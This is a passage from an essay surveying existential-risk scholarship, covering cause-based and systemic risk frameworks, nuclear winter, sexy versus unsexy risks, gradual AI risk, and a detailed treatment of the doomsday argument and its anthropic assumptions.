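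Assemblers are an awkward case for both sides. Drexler said that whoever built them first would gain enormous wealth and military power. If states always pursued such advantages, at least one should have tried very hard to build them. Yet forty years after *Engines of Creation*, little money is going into the work, though no treaty forbids it. Governments may have overlooked a great opportunity, which would count against military-economic adaptationism, or they may have agreed with Smalley that assemblers could not be built.

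## Tracing each catastrophe to a cause

In his proposals for assemblers and superintelligence, Bostrom took one technology at a time and asked how to stop it from causing a disaster. Most early researchers worked the same way. They named a hazard, traced the steps from its trigger to a global catastrophe, and looked for a step people could prevent. Beard and Torres call this the etiological approach, after the medical term for the study of causes.

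### Lists of causes

In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie began with dangers that people already recognised, including nuclear war, biological weapons, pollution and disease. He then added neglected dangers, both natural ones, such as eruptions, asteroids and exploding stars, and man-made ones, such as genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers and physics experiments. He also included the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system, which might have no single cause, and what he called risks from philosophy. One of these was negative utilitarianism, the view that people should aim only to reduce suffering. Someone who believed this might welcome a painless end to all life. Beard and Torres think the field lost this interest in people's motives with Bostrom's 2002 paper, which dealt almost entirely with technologies, and didn't seriously take it up again until 2017.

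Bostrom and Ćirković grouped the main chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) by type of cause:

| Part of the book | Some of the hazards |
|---|---|
| Risks from nature | Supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, exploding stars |
| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change, natural pandemics, artificial intelligence, physics experiments |
| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, engineered pathogens, nanotechnology, totalitarian government |

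This arrangement separates some dangers that share a remedy, such as natural pandemics and engineered pathogens. The same masks, hospitals and vaccine factories would help against both. It also places nuclear war among the hostile acts, although a false alarm could start one too. The book also contains other approaches. The systems engineer Yacov Haimes contributed a chapter on risk in interconnected systems, and the economist Robin Hanson described how a modest disaster could grow if it disrupted the cooperation a society depends on.

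### Work for specialists

The approach let specialists start work at once. An astronomer could study asteroids and a virologist could study pandemics without first agreeing on a theory of how civilisations fail. It also led to specific remedies, because a catastrophe that needs several steps has a probability equal to the product of their probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

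Halving any term halves the total, so people can work on whichever step is cheapest to prevent.

Asteroid defence is the best example of tracing a catastrophe to a cause. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and it reached that target by about 2011. In 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately struck a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Astronomers can now spot most of the largest threats years ahead, and engineers have some evidence that they could push one off course.

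Beard and Torres point out that the approach only works if a disaster has few causal pathways and researchers can model them simply. Asteroids meet these conditions unusually well. They follow predictable orbits, and they don't adapt to attempts to stop them as a terrorist or a rival government might.

### Nuclear war as a single chain

Nuclear winter is the classic case of a longer chain. Carl Sagan and four other scientists modelled it in the journal *Science* in 1983, and one of them, Richard Turco, gave it its name. The steps are as follows:

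1. Nuclear powers go to war and attack cities.
2. The cities burn in firestorms, which are fires hot enough to draw in air from all sides and drive smoke high into the sky.
3. Soot from the smoke reaches the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and stays there for years.
4. The soot blocks sunlight, so the land below becomes colder and drier.
5. Harvests fail for several years and people starve.

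The last step, starvation, could be by far the deadliest. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill about 360 million people directly and that more than five billion could starve within two years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a war this century is 10%, that a war has a 50% chance of causing large firestorms, that firestorms have a 50% chance of putting enough soot into the stratosphere, and that the soot has an 80% chance of causing a global famine. The chance of the whole sequence is

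0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2%

Researchers can also test the steps separately. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Nearly all the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere. Oil well fires differ from city fires, so this didn't refute the theory, but it showed that large fires don't always send soot into the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Other climate scientists dispute the team's assumptions about how much fuel would burn.

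Fewer weapons, better communication in a crisis and plans that avoid targeting cities could help break the chain. In principle, so could preparing for famine, one of its steps. But Beard and Torres write that concerned scientists often opposed measures such as civil defence and famine relief. The scientists feared that these would not work, and that leaders who thought a disaster was survivable would try less hard to prevent it.

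### The same war described another way

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a different description from disaster studies. They divide a risk into three parts:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of harm, vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake only threatens a town if its buildings can collapse and they stand in an earthquake zone. Applied to nuclear war, the scheme gives something like this:

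| Part | In a nuclear war | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The explosions, fires and soot | Disarmament, crisis hotlines, sparing cities |
| Vulnerability | Small food reserves, reliance on a few staple crops, missiles ready to launch on a warning | Larger reserves, foods that need little sunlight, more time to check a warning |
| Exposure | Countries that depend on imported food, fuel and fertiliser | Local production, agreements to keep trade moving |

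A plan that concentrates on preventing war and firestorms leaves out food and trade measures, which could reduce the number of deaths from a given amount of soot. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop, but countries that kept trading might save many people. Some foods could also still be produced under a darkened sky, including seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

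The second description also shows that the single chain is incomplete. A war that destroyed ports, refineries and fertiliser plants could cause famine in distant countries even if no soot reached the stratosphere. Preventing the third step would not help those countries, but stored food would help them either way.

Someone who traced every path from war to famine could find the same measures, but the three-part description leads researchers to look for weaknesses even when they can't predict which path a disaster will take.

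### When an ordinary shock is enough

Liu and colleagues also argue that a disaster can be existential even if the hazard that triggers it isn't, because a minor shock might bring down a very fragile civilisation. They call such endings "boring apocalypses", and they worry that people would feel safe once they had prevented pandemics and nuclear war, while social conflict or failing ecosystems slowly destroyed their world.

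Liu and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from histories of past civilisations. The historian Niall Ferguson compares a civilisation to a sandcastle that looks stable until one more grain brings it down. Earlier collapses stayed local because societies were separate. Liu and colleagues think a similar collapse today could spread everywhere, since people now depend on the same networks and crops.

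They sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, and match three of the kinds to ideas that lawyers already use:

| Kind | Source of the weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human, or living where we do | People need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive (omission) | People fail to act | Little public investment in foods for a volcanic winter |
| Active (negligence) | People act without enough care | Worldwide reliance on a few staple crops |
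| Intentional (intention) | People keep the weakness on purpose | Nuclear missiles that stand ready to launch on warning |

The last kind is easy to overlook in a list of hazards. Liu and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if there were no chance of their going off. Governments therefore accept some danger of accidental war to keep their threats credible. Because they keep this danger on purpose, removing it requires a change of policy rather than a technical repair, such as fixing a faulty warning system.

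People also expose themselves to danger for reasons that have little to do with survival. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, although it knew the city would remain unsafe. Residents had homes and a history there. A researcher who studied only hurricanes would not learn why people stayed in their path.

But the categories are hard to apply consistently. Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability but also include AI among their exposures, and most other researchers would call it a hazard. Researchers can't use the formula to settle such disputes, because nobody has defined units for its three parts. Liu and colleagues also concede that the detail they add makes it harder to decide on a response, and that trying to fix one weakness may create another.

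### Different disasters, the same failure

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 paper by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, classifies catastrophes by the critical systems they break, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention that let them happen. In an asteroid strike, for example, the critical system is food production, the damage spreads as dust in the atmosphere, and prevention fails because nobody can deflect the asteroid.

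Avin and colleagues then compared eight scenarios, including a supervolcano, a pandemic and nuclear war. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so the same emergency foods would help after any of them. Their causes are very different, though, and *Global Catastrophic Risks* covers war in a separate part from the other two. Avin and colleagues concluded that emergency food might deserve more attention than it gets when each hazard has its own specialists.

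How much more depends on numbers that the scheme doesn't contain. Avin and colleagues coloured the cells of their table by how many scenarios threaten a system, without regard to how likely each scenario is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a sun-blocking disaster this century is 2% from nuclear war, 0.5% from an eruption and 0.001% from an asteroid. A food programme that prevented a quarter of the resulting famines would lower the total risk by

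0.25 × (2% + 0.5% + 0.001%) ≈ 0.63 percentage points

Nuclear war alone accounts for 0.5 of those points, so the programme would be nearly as valuable even without the other hazards. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that setting priorities also requires estimates of probability, cost and effectiveness.

Their attention to failed prevention helps most when a single hazard has several possible origins. A pandemic that begins because a government neglected animal health needs a different remedy from one that begins with a laboratory leak, even if the virus is the same. A tsunami triggered the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, but the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Tracing the accident only to the tsunami would miss that conflict of interest.

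### Sexy and unsexy risks

Some dangers have no trigger to trace. Kuhlemann (2019), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. As Beard and Torres explain the distinction, sexy risks such as asteroid strikes and hostile AI have three features:

- They fit neatly into an existing discipline, so it is clear which experts should study them.
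- They strike suddenly, within hours or at most a few years.
- They involve advanced technology, which flatters people's ideas about human ingenuity.

Unsexy risks, such as soil erosion, water shortages and overfishing, span several disciplines and build up slowly. People get used to each small loss and forget what used to be normal. These risks also come from ordinary activities, such as having children and earning a living, which few politicians want to restrict. In the talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Kuhlemann argued that sexy risks get more money and attention even though some unsexy ones may be more urgent.

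Spending within the field gives this claim some support. *Democratising Risk* reports that by December 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, compared with $37 million for work on global catastrophic risk in general. The claim holds up much less well across society as a whole. Climate change also builds up slowly and crosses disciplines, yet the world spends over a trillion dollars a year on it, thousands of times what NASA spends on asteroid defence.

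Kuhlemann's main example, overpopulation, is also open to doubt. The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people could starve, but famines on that scale did not follow, partly because farmers adopted higher-yielding crops. In 2024 the UN projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline. Soil and water could still run short if consumption per person keeps rising.

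Part of the disagreement is ethical. Kuhlemann thinks extinction would be bad because it would harm the people alive at the time, so a disaster that kills half of humanity is close to the worst case. Bostrom, who also counted the loss of future generations, would need to know how soil erosion could lead to extinction or permanent collapse before giving it the same priority.

Cremer and Kemp combine these objections to hazard-centred assessment with their broader charge that the techno-utopian approach is methodologically flawed. Their criticism of technological determinism applies here too, because an analysis that begins when a machine escapes or a virus leaks does little to explain who paid for the research or why nobody stopped it. They want the field to use a wider range of methods and the public to help decide which risks are acceptable.

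### Predictions or checklists?

Researchers can quantify hazard, vulnerability and exposure for local disasters. *Resilience* (2026) describes how they estimate the chance of an earthquake above a given size from past records, and how much of a town it would destroy from the condition of local buildings. A breakdown that starts inside a system requires a different kind of model, because researchers have to work out how the failure of one part causes others to fail. Nothing comparable to earthquake records exists for the collapse of a worldwide civilisation, so the newer frameworks face the same shortage of data that led Bostrom to rely on subjective probability.

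The historical cases that fill this gap are not always reliable. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island as a society that cut down its palms and then lost its food supply, but in 2024 geneticists who studied ancient DNA from the island found no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived. Even where a civilisation did collapse, people usually survived and later built another one. Those histories can show how a society falls apart, but not that the damage would be permanent, which is what makes a risk existential.

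The COVID-19 pandemic was a rare test of a vulnerability score. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, and both then suffered heavy losses. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues later found that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and under-reporting. The index therefore had some predictive value, but a government that relied on its high rank would have been badly misled.

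Some theories of complex systems do make testable claims. Nathaniel Cooke's introduction for effective altruists describes Normal Accident Theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and that leave little time to correct a fault. Other researchers replied by studying high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control, which run demanding systems with very few accidents. The debate has produced evidence about how organisations can avoid disaster, although the organisations studied are far smaller than a civilisation.

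By this standard, the schemes of Kuhlemann, Liu and colleagues, and Avin and colleagues are mostly checklists. They have led researchers to consider food supplies, institutions and slow decline, and one practical result is the case for emergency foods. But they have not produced a probability of global collapse or a way to tell how close a society is to it.

### Why keep studying single causes?

Some hazards are so destructive that resilience would hardly matter. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that makes our region of space uninhabitable. No food reserve or well-run government would help, so the only protection is to prevent the experiment from going wrong. Anyone who thinks a hostile superintelligence could defeat every human defence has a similar reason to focus on how people build it.

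Tracing a cause also makes it easier to find mistakes. Critics of nuclear winter could attack the estimate of how much soot rises because Sagan's group had stated that step separately. The claim that civilisation is fragile is harder to refute because people can cite the same event as evidence of fragility or of resilience. For example, the container ship *Ever Given* disrupted trade around the world when it blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, but trade recovered within months.

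Systems researchers also need detailed work on hazards, because it tells them what kinds of shock to expect. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that research on sudden "knock out" events doesn't have to compete with research on slow or cascading failures. They cite studies suggesting that some mass extinctions required both a violent shock and an earlier loss of resilience among living things. If so, a biologist who studied only the asteroid or only the ecosystem would miss part of the explanation.

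### Sudden and gradual catastrophes from AI

The same dispute has since reappeared in research on AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one. In the decisive version, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or ends humanity's prospects. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

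Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem can make the others harder to solve. A government may struggle to respond to a cyberattack, for instance, if nobody trusts its statements and many people have lost their income.

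This gives researchers who worry about extinction a reason to work with those who study surveillance, bias and disinformation. But Kasirzadeh's account has the same main weakness as the other systemic accounts. It does not estimate how much accumulated harm would be critical, and it needs a further argument that the survivors of a collapse could never rebuild. It also still groups dangers by cause, because it singles out harms from AI even though a society weakened by them might collapse because of a drought or a war.

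*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the distinction differently, using "decisive" for rapid failures that arise when several systems interact, without any one AI pursuing a harmful goal. Its small-scale example is the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Prices soon recovered after people intervened. A disaster can be sudden without having a single cause, so speed and complexity are better treated as separate questions. Kuhlemann's typology also combines them, since its sexy risks are both sudden and easy to assign to one discipline.

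*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that interactions between failures don't always raise the expected loss, and that the expected loss is not the same as the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a communications failure and a power failure each have a 10% chance of occurring this year, and that each causes one unit of loss. If they are independent, the expected loss is 0.2 units and the chance of both is 1%. If both systems rely on the same faulty AI model and always fail together, the expected loss is still 0.2 units, but the chance of both rises to 10%. A society that could survive either failure but not both would then face ten times the risk of catastrophe.

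The expected loss also changes if the failures make each other worse. If the two together cost five units instead of two, the expected losses are

- when the failures are independent: 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.23
- when they always happen together: 0.10 × 5 = 0.50

To capture this difference, an analyst has to find out which systems share a model, how often they would fail together, and whether people could keep one running while repairing the other. Listing the two failures separately or just calling the system complex would miss the difference.

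## The doomsday argument

Bostrom's indirect method also includes arguments that don't depend on any particular hazard. They use anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers at a particular time and place. The best known is the doomsday argument, which concludes that people have underestimated the chance that humanity will end fairly soon.

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. John Leslie set it out in print in 1989 and defended it at length in *The End of the World*. Richard Gott, another astrophysicist, published a different version in *Nature* in 1993. The argument worried transhumanists in particular, because they hoped for a vast future in space. Bostrom (1997) called it "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view" in *The Doomsday argument*,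 a post to the Extropians' mailing list.

### From urns to people

*The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), illustrates the reasoning with two urns that look the same. One holds ten balls, numbered from 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the draw favours the small urn by

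(1 ÷ 10) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 100,000 to 1

The odds were even before the draw, so the chance that this is the small urn is now about 99.999%.

The doomsday argument puts people in place of balls and numbers them in order of birth. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so someone born recently has a birth rank of about 100 billion. Suppose that the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 100 trillion. If each person is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of having this one is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 100 trillion on the second. The ratio is

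100 trillion ÷ 200 billion = 500

Now suppose that someone has studied nuclear war, pandemics and the other hazards, and gives the smaller total a probability of 1%. The odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 500 makes them 500 to 99, and the probability of the smaller total becomes

500 ÷ (500 + 99) ≈ 83%

The doomsday argument adjusts a prior estimate of the risk of early human extinction, so the result depends on that estimate. Someone who began at 0.01% would end at about 5%. Leslie accepted the argument but still thought humanity would probably settle the galaxy.

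A small total does not have to mean a disaster either. The population could shrink and then last for a very long time. Or people could turn into posthumans so different from us that they do not count toward the total, in which case the argument only predicts that the change will come before many more humans have lived.

If the argument works, though, it badly weakens the case for giving the far future priority. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the total number of lives will be 10⁵², Bostrom's later figure for possible lives, and a 99% chance that it will be 200 billion. Before the doomsday adjustment, the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰. After it, the large future has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ and adds only two billion lives to the expected total. The argument reduces the probability of larger futures more, which cancels the effect of their size on the expected total.

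### Gott's version

Gott's argument needs neither birth ranks nor rival hypotheses. Suppose that someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its existence. There is a 95% chance that the moment falls outside the first 2.5% and the last 2.5%. If 97.5% of its time has passed, it has 1/39 of its past still to come. If only 2.5% has passed, it has 39 times its past to come. The 95% interval is therefore

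past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, which gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Gott had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The same reasoning gives a 50% chance that the Wall would last for between a third of its age and three times its age from then, or about 3 to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott accepted that the method fails when the moment of observation is special. A wedding guest, for instance, can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last.

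Bostrom redid the calculation using births instead of years, because the population has grown so much that a random person is more likely to live late in human history than early. With 100 billion births so far, the interval runs from 2.6 billion to 3.9 trillion more births. At the present rate of about 130 million a year, these would take between 20 years and 30,000 years. The upper limit is about 1/260 of the one calculated from years.

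Bostrom rejected Gott's version mainly because it ignores everything else a person knows. A conspirator with explosives ready to blow up Stonehenge should not expect it to last for centuries just because it is old. Carter and Leslie avoid this mistake by starting from a prior probability based on the actual hazards. The two versions agree only if the prior probability of each possible total number of humans is inversely proportional to that number. The chance that the total is more than k times your own birth rank is then 1/k, which reproduces Gott's intervals. That prior might be a fair way to express complete ignorance, but people know something about the threats to their survival.

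### Reasoning as a random person

Humans were not drawn at random like balls from an urn, so the argument needs a further premise, which Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. It holds that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all actual observers, past, present and future, in some suitable group called the reference class. This is a rule for setting degrees of belief and doesn't imply that anyone could have been born in a different century.

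Leslie supported this way of thinking with a story about an experiment that creates people in two batches, centuries apart. One batch has three people of one sex, and the other has 5,000 of the opposite sex. A woman who knows the plan, but not which batch was female, should be almost certain that it was the large one. If everyone in the experiment reasons this way, 5,000 are right and three are wrong. She would be mistaken to answer that her genes made her female, so she was bound to be in the female batch whatever its size.

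Many people have thought they could refute the argument quickly. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver published several objections in the journal *Mind* in 1998, and Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* answered them the following year. One objection was that the method has a poor record. In a species of 1,000 individuals, if each guesses that the total is at most twice its own rank, 501 are right, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Bostrom replied that Korb and Oliver had chosen the bet that a believer in the argument expects to win no more than half the time. If each individual instead guesses that the total is at most thirty times its rank, 967 are right.

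They also argued that a sample of one is too small to matter, although one ball was enough in the urn example. Their other objection was that the effect shrinks when one considers many possible totals instead of two. Bostrom tested this second claim with their own numbers, in which every total up to 2,048 billion is equally likely and the reader is the 60 billionth person. He found that the argument cuts the expected population by 43%, but he compared the expected number of future people before the adjustment with the expected number of all people, past and future, after it. The expected total falls from 1,054 billion to 562 billion, or by 47%, which slightly strengthens his case.

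Another common objection is that a prehistoric hunter could have used the argument and been wrong. Misleading a few unusually placed people does not by itself make a method bad. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth, 90% of them will be right.

### Does existing count as evidence?

A more serious reply is to accept the inference from birth rank and add a second inference that cancels it. The more people there are, the more chances you had to be one of them, so your existence may be evidence that many people exist. Bostrom called this the self-indication assumption. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers that hypothesis implies. The table applies it to the same two totals.

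| Evidence taken into account | Odds of 200 billion against 100 trillion | Probability of 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Also your existence | 1 to 49,500 | 0.002% |
| Also your birth rank | 500 to 49,500 | 1% |

For any hypothesis that N people will ever live, self-indication multiplies its probability by N and having a particular birth rank multiplies it by 1/N, so the two effects cancel exactly.

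Bostrom's next chapter, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, traces the idea to a 1992 paper by Dennis Dieks and credits Kopf and colleagues with first showing, in 1994, that the cancellation is exact. It also describes a case in which the argument fails without self-indication. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each, but not which kind humanity is. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to belong to a large civilisation, but only one in 1,000 members of a large civilisation is among its first 200 billion people, as you are. The two factors cancel, leaving your original estimate unchanged. Bostrom concluded that the simple argument works only if there are no "outsiders", meaning observers who belong in the reference class but whom the calculation leaves out. Merely suspecting that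 aliens exist doesn't defeat the argument, because someone who doesn't know what share of civilisations are short-lived should, on the same reasoning, raise their estimate of that share.

Bostrom objects to self-indication with a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. The first implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the second a universe with a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher who accepts self-indication tells them not to bother. The second theory implies a trillion times as many observers, so the philosopher already considers it a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher would still consider the second a million times more likely. If there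 is any initial chance that the universe is infinite, self-indication makes it certain.

Bostrom argued that birth ranks don't help the philosopher, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. Bradley Monton disagreed because he thought another fact, such as coming from Earth, could take the place of a birth rank. A random observer is less likely to come from Earth if there are more observers elsewhere. In his *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, an annotated list of papers, Bostrom replied that everybody comes from some planet, so everyone would have the same reason to favour the smaller universe.

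The self-sampling assumption also leads to strange results, as Bostrom showed with a story about Adam and Eve, who know that they will have billions of descendants if Eve becomes pregnant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of pregnancy is one half and that a pregnancy would eventually lead to 100 billion people. If Adam and Eve are the only people who ever live, they are certain to be the first two. If there are 100 billion people, a random person has a 2 in 100 billion chance of being one of the first two. Adam and Eve should therefore put the chance of pregnancy at about 1 in 50 billion and conclude that they don't need contraception. Leslie was willing to accept results like this, but most people would find them at least as hard to believe as the philosopher's claim.

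Ken Olum defended the self-indication assumption against Bostrom's criticisms in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002). Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, replied that the defence failed, but that people could consistently reject both self-indication and the doomsday argument. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* also found the arguments for self-indication flawed or inconclusive. These replies weaken one way of rejecting the doomsday argument, but they give no reason to accept the argument.

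### Which observers count?

The self-sampling assumption can't give an answer until someone specifies the reference class. It might include every conscious being, every human, or only the people who have heard of the doomsday argument, and the choice affects the result. Suppose that there is a 25% chance that humanity will end by 2100, after 110 billion people have lived, and that otherwise another trillion people will follow. Suppose also that only 10 billion people by 2100 will have known that James Watson and Francis Crick discovered the structure of DNA, but that everyone born later would know it. A reader who knows it belongs to both groups:

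| Reference class | Members if humanity ends by 2100 | Members if it continues | Probability of ending by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 110 billion | 1,110 billion | 77% |
| Humans who know about Watson and Crick | 10 billion | 1,010 billion | 97% |

The example is Bostrom's, though the numbers are invented. He used it against Leslie, who thought that people could choose whatever reference class suited their question, just as someone counting the red balls in an urn could define red broadly or narrowly. Leslie said that if a narrow class gave an absurdly frightening answer, a suitable prior would correct it. But both rows of the table describe the same event and start from the same 25% prior, so the prior can't remove the conflict between them.

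Very narrow classes give absurd results. If people counted only those born on their own birthday or after 2002, they would all have been extraordinarily early members in January 2003 and should have expected humanity to end within months. Other narrow classes remove the effect. In an earlier draft of the 1999 paper, Bostrom imagined that the class contains only people who think about the doomsday argument and that nobody will think about it after the present era. Everyone in the class then has an early birth rank whether or not humanity survives, so an early rank is not evidence either way.

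### What Bostrom thought

Beard and Torres write that Bostrom developed Leslie's ideas further, arguing in one case that the doomsday argument is "alive and kicking". In his 2002 paper on existential risks, however, Bostrom wrote that the argument might be theoretically sound but that applying it to our actual case "would be a mistake". The phrase "alive and kicking" could therefore mislead readers into thinking he believed the argument.

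Bostrom had not changed his position. "Alive and kicking", in the title of the 1999 paper, means that Korb and Oliver had failed to refute the argument. He ended that paper's summary by calling for more work to find out "what, if anything, is wrong" with the argument. He also described the choice of reference class as a serious, unsolved problem for anyone who accepts it. The 2002 paper claims that some conditions for applying the argument are not met, citing the 1999 paper and *Anthropic Bias*. It doesn't name the conditions, but the two cited works discuss two candidates at length: that there are no outsiders and that the reference class includes people in the far future.

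He was more explicit in *Anthropic Bias*. In the chapter that introduces the argument, he wrote "I think DA [the doomsday argument] ultimately fails" and added that people should not dismiss it for the wrong reasons. He gave his own reason four chapters later, in *Observation Selection Theory*, and explained it with a machine that tosses a fair coin. On tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard. On heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then sees himself in a mirror.

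Under the self-sampling assumption, a man who sees that he has a black beard should think tails twice as likely as heads, because every man created on tails has a black beard but only half of those created on heads do. The doomsday argument has the same structure, with an early birth rank in place of the black beard and the people of the far future in place of the second man.

Bostrom's solution was to sample "observer-moments", short stretches of an observer's life, and to let the reference class depend on what the observer knows at that moment. A man who has just seen his black beard knows something that a man in the dark does not, so he may limit his reference class to moments when someone knows he has a black beard. Everyone in that class has a black beard however the coin landed. Seeing his beard therefore gives him no evidence about the coin, and he should still think heads and tails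 equally likely. Similarly, someone who knows they live early in human history may leave people of the far future out of their class.

The drawback is that the man changes his mind when he finds that his beard is black. While he was still in the dark, he would have agreed that, if it was black, tails was twice as likely as heads, but now he no longer thinks so. Bostrom replies that the man has lost information as well as gained it, because he is no longer at a moment of ignorance, so the usual rule for updating beliefs doesn't apply.

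The reference class can't be as narrow as possible, either. In a large enough universe, a few observers will have hallucinated almost any measurement. If astronomers counted only observers with exactly the same evidence as themselves, they could never use a measurement to favor one theory of the universe over another. Bostrom therefore required a somewhat wider class, but he saw nothing that would force people to include their distant descendants. He expected the choice to always be partly subjective.

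Bostrom held that nobody is obliged to accept the doomsday argument, but that someone who chooses a very broad reference class, and accepts what the story of Adam and Eve then implies, may accept it without being irrational. The book's last chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, describes the argument as "much shakier and hence non-compelling" compared with the scientific uses of anthropic reasoning, which give nearly the same answer for any sensible reference class. This is milder than his criticism in the paper, where he called using the argument a mistake. Bostrom (2008), in *The doomsday argument*, still wrote that nobody had found a simple or trivial flaw in it, which is consistent with his view that the flaw is complicated.

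### Later replies

Some later writers have tried to do without the idea of a random observer. In 2006 the statistician Radford Neal proposed that people should use everything they know about themselves, including all their memories, and ask how likely it is that someone with exactly those memories exists. A person alive today would exist whether humanity ended in 2100 or lasted for a million years, so their existence gives no reason to expect either. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) accepts that this refutes Leslie's version but doubts that it refutes Gott's. It attributes Gott's result to representing ignorance by a single probability distribution, which produces definite predictions even when a person knows nothing. It argues that a set of distributions represents ignorance better and doesn't lead to such a prediction.

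Stuart Armstrong turned the question into one about choices in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011). A person can have a coupon that pays out if X happens or one that pays out if Y happens. X and Y are equally likely, but X would lead to a much larger human population and Y has no effect on population. A person who wants to raise average happiness prefers the coupon for Y, because a prize for one person does little for the average in a very large population. If X has even odds and would raise the total population from 200 billion to 100 trillion, the coupon for Y is worth about 250 times as much to them. They behave as if they believed the doomsday argument, although they think X and Y are equally likely. A person who wants to raise total happiness doesn't mind which coupon they get. On this account, the dispute over doomsday is partly about values.

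Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, tried to revive the argument in a form that self-indication can't cancel. The idea is that a preference for more observers in the universe as a whole need not favour more observers here, because the extra ones could live elsewhere. Fergus Simpson arrives at a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year, which comes to

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18% over a century

Whether this escapes the cancellation depends on assumptions about the rest of the universe. If the universe's total population is fixed regardless of how long civilisations last, shorter-lived civilisations must be more numerous, so more people have early birth ranks like ours and the doomsday effect survives. If the number of civilisations is fixed instead, longer-lived ones add people to the total, and self-indication cancels the effect as before. Nobody has evidence that would settle which assumption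 is better.

The basic disagreement has continued. In 2021 the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that a careful version of the rule that beliefs should match known chances defuses the doomsday argument. That year, Joe Carlsmith compared the two assumptions at length and preferred self-indication, despite the presumptuous philosopher problem and serious difficulties with infinite universes.

### Can it help to set a prior?

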